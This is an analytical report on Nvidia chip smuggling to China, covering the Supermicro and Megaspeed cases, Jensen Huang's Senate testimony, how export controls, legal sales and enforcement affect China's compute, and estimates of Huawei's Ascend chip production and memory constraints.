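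The Supermicro case is more than six times the size of any other. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker, and Steven Chang, who used to manage its Taiwan office. The servers allegedly went to a company in Southeast Asia that was passing them on to China. Grunewald, citing press reports, names the company as OBON, in Bangkok, and notes that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity. In the first indictment, prosecutors said that servers worth $510 million had reached China, all in the spring of 2025, and that most of what the company ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the company's $2.5 billion in orders reached China.

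The Justice Department added a third defendant to the case on 8 December (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) identifies him as Sam Shao, a Chinese citizen. Shao owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026).

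Seizures are small beside these sums. Malaysia's biggest recent seizure, in October 2026, was a shipment of servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In the Taiwanese case, Morales (2026) reports in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* that the authorities stopped 56 of 64 servers in one batch because of problems with the paperwork, but 74 servers reached China in all.

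### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting them out was generally legal at the time, but sellers needed a licence to supply Megaspeed if its headquarters or ultimate parent was actually in China. Investigators therefore have to establish whether either was and, separately, whether Megaspeed sent chips to China.

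Press reports based on corporate and trade records describe Megaspeed's history. McGuire notes that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to a new Singapore company. BIS had tightened the rules on Chinese-owned buyers about three weeks before the transfer. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then became its main customer and reportedly lent it money, taking its Malaysian business as collateral. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion.

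This evidence suggests that Chinese interests had considerable influence over a nominally Singaporean company, but it does not prove smuggling. C4ADS found that the company had a complicated network of owners who may have ties to China.

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips are equivalent to 111,000 H100s, since about 80% appear to be B200s. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025.

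Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's case total falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. However, Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. People familiar with a related Chinese company told The Information that Megaspeed either rented chips out or shipped them there. Two people who know Alice Huang told the same outlet that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. Nobody has established how many of those chips were Megaspeed's.

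The December indictment is the most serious allegation because it comes from prosecutors. It alleges that the defendants in the Supermicro case sent servers to China for Megaspeed and other customers. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the indictment as an addition to the earlier allegations. If the Supermicro and Megaspeed supply chains overlapped, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice in April, because it treated the two as separate cases and added them together.

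Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Nvidia denies wrongdoing, and the Chinese government has called the related accusations of espionage baseless.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

The matter became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

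Jensen Huang had long said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

He was more guarded about Megaspeed. Huang (2026) said in his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This covers only Nvidia's own customers, and only what Nvidia believed about them. Most smuggled chips pass through other companies first, so the statement could be true however many reached China.

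Huang also said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed refused to show Nvidia's inspectors some servers that were still in their boxes. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying in his earlier denials, he replied that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Both statements can be honest if he had suspicions and later dismissed them, but he made the second five days before the new indictment.

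McGuire writes that after Megaspeed was put on a no-ship list, it continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres.

Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. McGuire calls the answers "evasive and noncommittal". This is odd because Huang had said only weeks earlier that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. He also did not say how many chips had gone to other Chinese shell companies, or whether anyone at Nvidia had recognised Megaspeed as one.

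Huang promised to cooperate with investigators and described new software, Fleet Intelligence, that helps Nvidia locate its chips. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. For Megaspeed, investigators could start with the serial numbers of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in its first audit.

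## Does smuggling show that the controls do not work?

Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls. Whether the controls work depends on how many chips China would have had without them. People have drawn three different conclusions from the same evidence.

One argument drawn from smuggling is that the controls are futile. Quartz reported that a thriving black market had made the argument over easing them "largely academic". When President Trump announced the H200 sales, Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) made the milder point that China already had many Nvidia chips, so the decision might matter less than either the company or its critics expected. Nvidia also considers the controls useless, but for a different reason. In Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, a company spokesman said they had "only fueled America's foreign competitors".

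Others conclude that the government should enforce the controls better. CNAS argued in 2025 that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" the controls and proposed ways to stop it. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, both parties took this view. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said "that door must be slammed shut" (reported by Mollman). Referring to Jensen Huang, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

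Smuggling could also be used to argue for legal sales, which would undercut smugglers because companies that can buy H200s openly have no reason to buy them from criminals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule does not include smuggling among its reasons for allowing H200 sales, but critics of the sales have answered the argument anyway. An opinion article in The Hill about the H20 accepted that Chinese buyers could already use the black market, but argued that buying directly from Nvidia would get them more chips, sooner and at lower prices.

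### Counting China's compute

The compute available to Chinese companies comes from four sources:

total = Chinese-made + licensed + smuggled + rented

All four have to be in the same unit, such as H100-equivalents. "Licensed" here covers every lawful purchase, including chips like the A800 that needed no licence at the time. Rented chips are mostly outside China, but they belong in the total because Chinese developers use them.

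The effect of the controls is the difference between this total and what it would have been under another policy. Suppose that China would have bought 2 million American chips under free trade, but under the controls it buys none lawfully and smuggles in 400,000. The controls have then reduced China's supply of American chips by 1.6 million, before counting any replacements. The table adds figures for those replacements. Every number in it is hypothetical, and all the chips are equally powerful.

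| Source | Free trade | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American chips bought lawfully | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | 400,000 |
| Extra Chinese production | 0 | 500,000 |
| Extra renting abroad | 0 | 300,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 |

In this example, the controls still leave China with 800,000 fewer chips than under free trade, even though 400,000 are smuggled in. Smuggling alone would cancel the effect only if it reached 2 million chips. But if China would have bought only 500,000 chips under free trade, the same 400,000 smuggled chips would leave the controls with almost no effect, even before substitution.

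The choice of baseline also explains why supporters and opponents of the controls can cite the same estimate. Opponents can say that smuggling has given China 400,000 chips it would not have under perfect enforcement, and supporters can say that China still has 1.6 million fewer than it would under free trade. Both are right, but neither comparison shows whether the benefits of the controls outweigh their drawbacks.

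There is some evidence for a baseline of about 2 million chips, meaning what Chinese companies would buy under free trade. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, is 24% of 2 million. The comparison is rough. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, and Nvidia did not have that many H200s to sell. But under free trade many of these companies would have bought Blackwells, so the order figure may understate the compute they wanted.

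Beijing's policy matters more, because companies may want 2 million chips, but China's government can refuse to let them in, and in 2026 it mostly did. If it would have admitted only 500,000 a year regardless of US policy, smuggling at the rate Epoch AI estimates would nearly cancel out the effect of the US controls. The argument that the controls are futile is therefore more persuasive for 2026 than for the years before Beijing began discouraging purchases.

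Smuggling does not seem to have met Chinese developers' demand for chips. CNAS (2026) notes that Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck to their progress. They may say so partly to persuade Beijing to allow imports, but they would have little reason to ask for imports if smugglers could supply all the chips they wanted at a tolerable price.

### Would legal sales drive out the smugglers?

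Suppose each licensed chip displaces *k* smuggled chips of the same power. The change in China's total is then:

change = licensed chips × (1 − *k*)

If Washington licenses 100,000 chips and *k* is 0.3, smugglers sell 30,000 fewer and China gains 70,000. If *k* is 1, the total stays the same. Only if *k* is greater than 1 does China end up with less compute. (This assumes that the licensed chips don't also replace rented or Chinese-made ones, which would reduce the gain.)

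Ordinary purchasing would not push *k* above 1, because a company that needs 1,000 chips and gets them legally will cancel orders for at most 1,000 smuggled ones. If the legal chips are cheaper, it may well buy more than it had planned. Some licensed chips will also go to companies that would never have bought from smugglers.

Legal sales could reduce the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Smugglers have fixed costs, such as front companies and warehouses, and might abandon a route altogether if they lost their best customers to legal sellers. Or the US government could make a licence conditional on the buyer giving up its smuggled chips. A company might give up 1,500 smuggled chips that nobody will repair in exchange for 1,000 legal ones that come with support. The conditions BIS summarised in January cover only the chips under the licence, not others the buyer already has.

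Legal sales also cannot displace more smuggled chips than there are. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May 2026. Suppose all were H200s and all arrived within a year. Even if they displaced all of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers supply annually, China would still gain about 400,000. Smuggling would have to be nearly twice that estimate for sales on this scale to leave China's total compute unchanged. Legal sales could in theory reduce China's compute if the programme were small, but almost certainly not if it used the whole allowance.

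Some evidence suggests that *k* is above zero. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* says that when Chinese customs held H200s at the border, buyers with an "urgent need" considered getting the same chips from smugglers. Some of them would presumably have bought the chips legally if they could. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, says that uncertainty over H200 exports helped raise the price of smuggled B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. This implies that at least some buyers regard the two as substitutes.

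Other evidence suggests that *k* is well below 1, mainly because smugglers sell better chips than those Washington licenses. In July 2025, DigiTimes found that demand for smuggled B200s, H100s and H200s remained strong after the United States relaxed its restrictions on the H20. This is a weak test, because few H20s could have arrived by then, but the pattern has continued. Epoch AI thinks roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while the best chips China can buy legally are still from the H200's generation. Fadilpasic (2026) reported small licensed shipments by September in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, but traders were still offering B300 servers in November, at higher prices than before.

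A B200 does the work of more than two H200s, so China's total computing power would fall if a buyer took one H200 instead of one B200. The break-even point would be about 0.4 B200s replaced for each H200 sold. But someone willing to pay a smuggler's price for a Blackwell chip probably wants its speed or memory, and is less likely to settle for an H200.

Some customers of smugglers cannot switch to legal purchases. The H200 policy excludes military users, the buyers who worry US officials most, so *k* is zero for an army laboratory's purchases of smuggled chips.

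The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, concludes that legal sales "supplement" China's smuggling operations (FDD 2026). It gives no measurement of *k*, and nobody else seems to have measured it either. A good test would compare black-market H200 prices in Chinese cities before and after large licensed deliveries. Beijing's restrictions have prevented a clean test, since most of the approved chips never arrived. On present evidence, *k* is much more likely to be between 0 and 1 than above 1.

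Legal sales can still be worthwhile when *k* is below 1. BIS learns who the buyer is and can require it to screen its own customers, whereas BIS gets no such information about smuggled chips. The government also collects its 25%, or $675 million on 100,000 H200s at $27,000 each. The Carnegie Endowment suggests exporting chips gradually and using each shipment as leverage, which might increase Nvidia's share of the Chinese market without giving up the overall American lead. These benefits are reasons to accept the increase in Chinese compute that the sales would still cause.

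### What smuggling costs the buyer

A count of smuggled chips leaves out what buyers lose by getting them illegally, which is easiest to see in the price. The table shows prices for servers with eight Blackwell chips. The first row comes from DigiTimes and the next two from The Standard. The June prices are Financial Times figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, and the last row comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

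| Date | Chip | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | | about 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | about $570,000 | about $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | B300 | about $1 million | about $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | B300 | more than $1.1 million | nearly $400,000 | about 2.8 |
| November 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4 million | | 5 to 6 |

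The American prices for April and June are inconsistent, perhaps because they are for different configurations, and the November figure is the highest asking price, not a typical sale. Even so, servers clearly became more expensive in China. In late 2025 a Chinese buyer paid only about 14% more than an American one, which fits the distributor's remark that there was no shortage. A company with $100 million could buy about 175 servers then and 100 in April.

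Prices for older hardware rose too. Servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan (about $82,000) by June. Renting a chip inside China used to be cheaper than in the United States because smuggled chips were abundant, but by June it cost as much or more.

Four industry sources told Reuters that the sharpest price increase followed the prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026. If they are right, enforcement can make a large difference. But around the same time, Chinese customs were blocking imports of the legal alternative, and several Chinese developers were handling six or seven times as much text in February and March as in December. Strong worldwide demand can't explain much of the rise, because the American price in the same report rose only 10%. The prosecution probably accounts for a good part of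 it, but these figures cannot separate its effect from that of Beijing's import freeze.

The buyer also loses the manufacturer's help. Nvidia says it gives smuggled systems no support or repairs, and calls building data centres from them a "dead-end". Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but the lack of support is a real disadvantage. It is likely to grow with the size of the system, because a training run across thousands of chips can stall when a few of them fail.

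Smuggling chips in small batches also limits their use, because eight-chip servers that reach dozens of buyers through different dealers do not form a large training cluster. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue similarly in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that small amounts of compute outside a proposed international system for monitoring AI chips would probably not stop the system from governing the most powerful models.

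That reassurance is limited, because scattered servers are good enough for running models, which is what cyber operations and disinformation mostly need. The planned sites are also not all small. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts. That averages roughly 3,200 a site, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. The companies may not have obtained the chips, but the Supermicro case also involves thousands of servers.

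### What stronger enforcement could change

Enforcement can also push smuggling onto other routes, so stopping 1,000 chips reduces China's total by 1,000 only if the buyers don't replace them. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) reports that in late 2025 sellers began redirecting shipments through Europe and then Hong Kong. November's country-wide licence requirements do not cover exports to Europe. Smugglers who still get through also earn more because prices are higher. In April, a smuggler who bought a B300 server at the American price could sell it in China for $450,000 more, before expenses.

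Restricting one source of compute can increase the supply from another. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the November rule on renting. If some of them end up in China, the rule will have increased smuggled compute while reducing rented compute.

BIS has too few people and too little money to track every chip. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that even this would not fully close the gap, partly because the agency's technology is outdated. It proposes that exporters and accredited private auditors do more of the checking. The objection is that private companies have their own interests, and McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair shows the danger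 of outsourcing enforcement to them. An independent auditor should be more reliable than a seller checking its own customer, but BIS has no accreditation system for such auditors yet.

The cheapest check is a paper audit, in which an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs to its final site. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. The trail also gets harder to follow after the first sale. Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips.

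Inspectors can instead visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the export records. This works better but takes a lot of staff, and a determined smuggler can still deceive them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants replaced servers already sent to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Inspectors could guard against replicas by testing whether the machines run. They could also tell a customer at short notice to send back specific chips, chosen at random, which the customer could not do if those chips were in China. Avellar and Grunewald consider such return requests highly effective, but nobody uses them for export controls yet.

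A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. The method needs few staff and gives almost immediate results, but it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that ordinary network delays also force the verifier to allow a margin of error. They propose building a radio into the chip's package to make the timing more precise, but have tested the idea only in simulation.

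Reporting software like Nvidia's is simpler, but the data centre operator installs it and can remove it. These methods can be useful even if they can be beaten. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining them to make evasion more expensive, running timing checks routinely and inspecting where something looks wrong.

Congress may soon make some of this compulsory through the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill in the defence package. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could involve inspections, company statements or location signals from the chip.

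The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing. The bill's text also weakens the industry's objection, because it requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law.

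That flexibility could also leave the checks too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, observes that Commerce could choose one mechanism from the list and that inspections need only be "periodic". Data centre operators who know when inspectors are coming can prepare. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits or location signals, but the March text does not oblige it to. Even a strict version would apply only to chips exported or transferred after the requirement begins, so it would do little to find the several hundred thousand already in China.

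## How much of the shortfall can China make for itself?

In 2026 Chinese companies will make AI chips with roughly the computing power of 1.1 million H200s, and Huawei will make the equivalent of about 870,000 of those. The total is a little over half of the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. More than two-fifths of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory, which Chinese firms stockpiled before the US controls or smugglers have brought in since.

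Most of these figures come from a study by Epoch AI that estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory will support.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Its latest model, the 950, comes in two versions.

| Chip | In volume from | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 3,200 |
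| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 54,000 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | about 140,000 | 22,000 |

Huawei's 950 has a third less total processing performance (TPP) than the chip it replaces, mainly because Huawei shrank the processor to make it easier to manufacture.

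Huawei's 950PR and 950DT share a processor but have different memory. Huawei built the 950PR to process the prompt, the first step in answering, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It gave that version slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones. Generating the answer depends on fast memory, so Huawei keeps its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which does that step.

TrendForce, summarising work by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that Huawei planned no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has since brought one version of the 960 forward to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei's roadmap doubles performance with each generation, which would give the 960 a TPP of about 16,000, just above the H200's. Rubin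 would still be almost nine times as fast.

### Turning units into H200s

The table converts Huawei's mix of chips into H200 equivalents so it can be compared with American chips. It multiplies the number of each chip by its TPP, adds the results and divides by the H200's TPP of 15,832, using Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Total TPP (billions) | H200 equivalents |
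| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 6.00 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 5.16 | 326,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 1.92 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.64 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 13.72 | 867,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 because it rates the 910C slightly higher. By either total, Huawei's output for the year roughly equals the 879,868 chips BIS had approved for China by May, if those were all H200s.

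Only the first and third rows could continue without foreign memory, and they add up to 500,000 H200s.

Counting memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic gives a similar total, equivalent to about 800,000 H200s, but the chips contribute different shares of it. The 950PR makes up half the units but provides less than a third of the bandwidth.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI chip output by computing power. On that assumption, its rivals, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, would add about 220,000 H200 equivalents. Cambricon, the strongest of the start-ups, wants to more than triple its output in 2026. TrendForce (2025) doubted that it could, because so many designers are competing for the same production lines at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

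### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' (CFR) *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached almost the same percentage using assumptions that were deliberately generous to Huawei. It found that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the computing power it produced would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CFR described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate for 2025, but Epoch AI now uses that number as its central estimate. CFR's conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly.

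The largest gap is between Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips in 2026 and an earlier forecast of about 300,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) predicted that a shortage of HBM would cut production to that level, from 805,000 chips in 2025, unless smugglers or the Chinese memory maker CXMT supplied more. Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is fairly close to SemiAnalysis' forecast. The rest of the difference comes from foreign memory and from the 950PR. SemiAnalysis was broadly right about the shortage, but Huawei responded by leaving HBM out of half its chips.

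US officials' estimates of Chinese AI chip output were first too low and then probably too high. They put 2025 output at 200,000 chips, a quarter of what independent analysts now estimate. Officials may have been counting only what Chinese factories could make, while the analysts counted everything Huawei assembled, including chips with Taiwanese parts. The White House later expected "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which looks impossible given the memory supply alone. Each 910C needs eight of the 16-gigabyte HBM stacks in Huawei's stockpile, so 2 million chips would need 16 million stacks. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million and had already used most of them.

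The Institute for Progress has a lower estimate, which Feith cites in a Hudson Institute paper. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1% to 2% of American output. Measured by TPP, that equals 210,000 to 550,000 H200s. The estimate may not include chips with foreign memory, since 750,000 950PRs alone would equal about 111,000 B300s, the middle of the range.

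Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the share even lower, equating 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips to under 1% of its American competitors' output. The share would be about 1.6% using the Institute for Progress's figure for American output, 6.89 million B300s.

Huawei's own statements are more useful on supply than on sales. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips this year, the same number as Epoch AI's median. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* implies an average of only $8,000 a chip at that volume, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. Huawei may sell its other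 models at very low prices, or it may not deliver all 1.5 million chips by December.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, also says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is plausible, but Beijing has turned away most of Nvidia's chips, so it doesn't show how much Huawei can produce. The forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* doesn't measure production either. If China stopped importing chips altogether, the domestic share would be 100% even if production fell.

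Huawei's output is only 4% of Nvidia's, but at 13.72 billion TPP it is still more than 400 times the TPP of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3.

### The chips that came from Taiwan

Huawei designs its chips but depends on a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to make most of them. The United States cut Huawei off from the world's leading foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, in 2020. Huawei got around this by ordering through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, and obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Each wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into rectangles called dies, and Huawei's 910C chip contains two large ones.

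SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these TSMC dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. SemiAnalysis also put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Even with two dies in every chip, those shipments would have required only 2.6 million dies. The TSMC dies could therefore have supplied all the chips Huawei shipped in those two years, though Huawei also used some dies from SMIC.

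Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart a 910C and found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. The 800,000 chips of 2025 show how many Huawei could assemble with access to foreign parts, so they are a poor guide to what China could make without them.

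TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after investigators identified one of its dies in a Huawei product. Foundries had relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip's purpose, so in January 2025 BIS began to presume that any chip made on an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. At first a foundry could overcome this presumption if BIS had approved the designer, or if a trusted packaging firm confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a similar process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, a single 910C die of about 665 square millimetres would have around 44 billion, which is over the limit.

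Neither this rule nor the stricter November 2026 version can recover dies that Huawei already has, but SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out by about mid-2026. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC.

### Memory is the tightest constraint

In 2026, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips China can make, because it is the slowest of the stages needed to produce a usable chip.

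The first stage is lithography, in which a machine prints the circuit onto the wafer with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Netherlands has never let it sell them to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. It expects a gap of that size to last until 2030.

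Extra passes also mean more defects. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70% of them work. That gives a *D* of about 0.0026. On the same process, 18% of 910C dies would work, against 35% of the 950's smaller 400-square-millimetre dies.

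A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger 910C dies or 143 of the smaller 950 dies. Around 14 of the 910C dies would work, enough for seven chips with a combined TPP of 84,000. Around 50 of the 950 dies would work, enough for 25 chips with a combined TPP of 200,000. Huawei therefore gets more than twice as much computing power from each wafer by making the slower 950.

The real yields are secret. *China AI Chips*, by the marketing consultancy ChoZan, gives a range of 20% to 40% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, which at least fits the calculation. Manufacturers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

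Even at these yields, SMIC seems to have enough capacity for Huawei. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate contain 2.14 million dies. At 50 working dies a wafer, and with one finished package in five failing, making them takes about 4,500 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis conservatively expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone chips and other designers' AI chips need much of that, so smaller firms may still struggle to get capacity. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished chip, compared with three for similar work at TSMC, so a decision to make more takes most of a year to increase output.

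Memory is different, because Huawei has been living off a stockpile. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the controls took effect. Epoch AI works out what was left at the start of 2026 as follows:

1. 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes. If Huawei got 80%, it had 166 million.
2. It made about 300,000 older Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. Allowing for packages that failed, these used 122 million gigabytes.
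3. The remaining 45 million or so would support about 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei stockpile enough for another 150,000 chips. It inferred the smuggling from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls this part of its estimate highly speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT is supposed to take over. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei's "own" HBM had no named source. If Chinese HBM for the 950DT has not arrived in quantity, Huawei's total for 2026 could be up to 14% lower, or the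 chips may contain more smuggled memory than Epoch AI thinks.

As CXMT expands, the weakness of each chip will become the bigger problem. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that to fall to 11 times by 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times to 9. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make chips equivalent to about a million H200s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That is only slightly more than it makes now with foreign help, although chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, could add to the total. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H200s in 2030.

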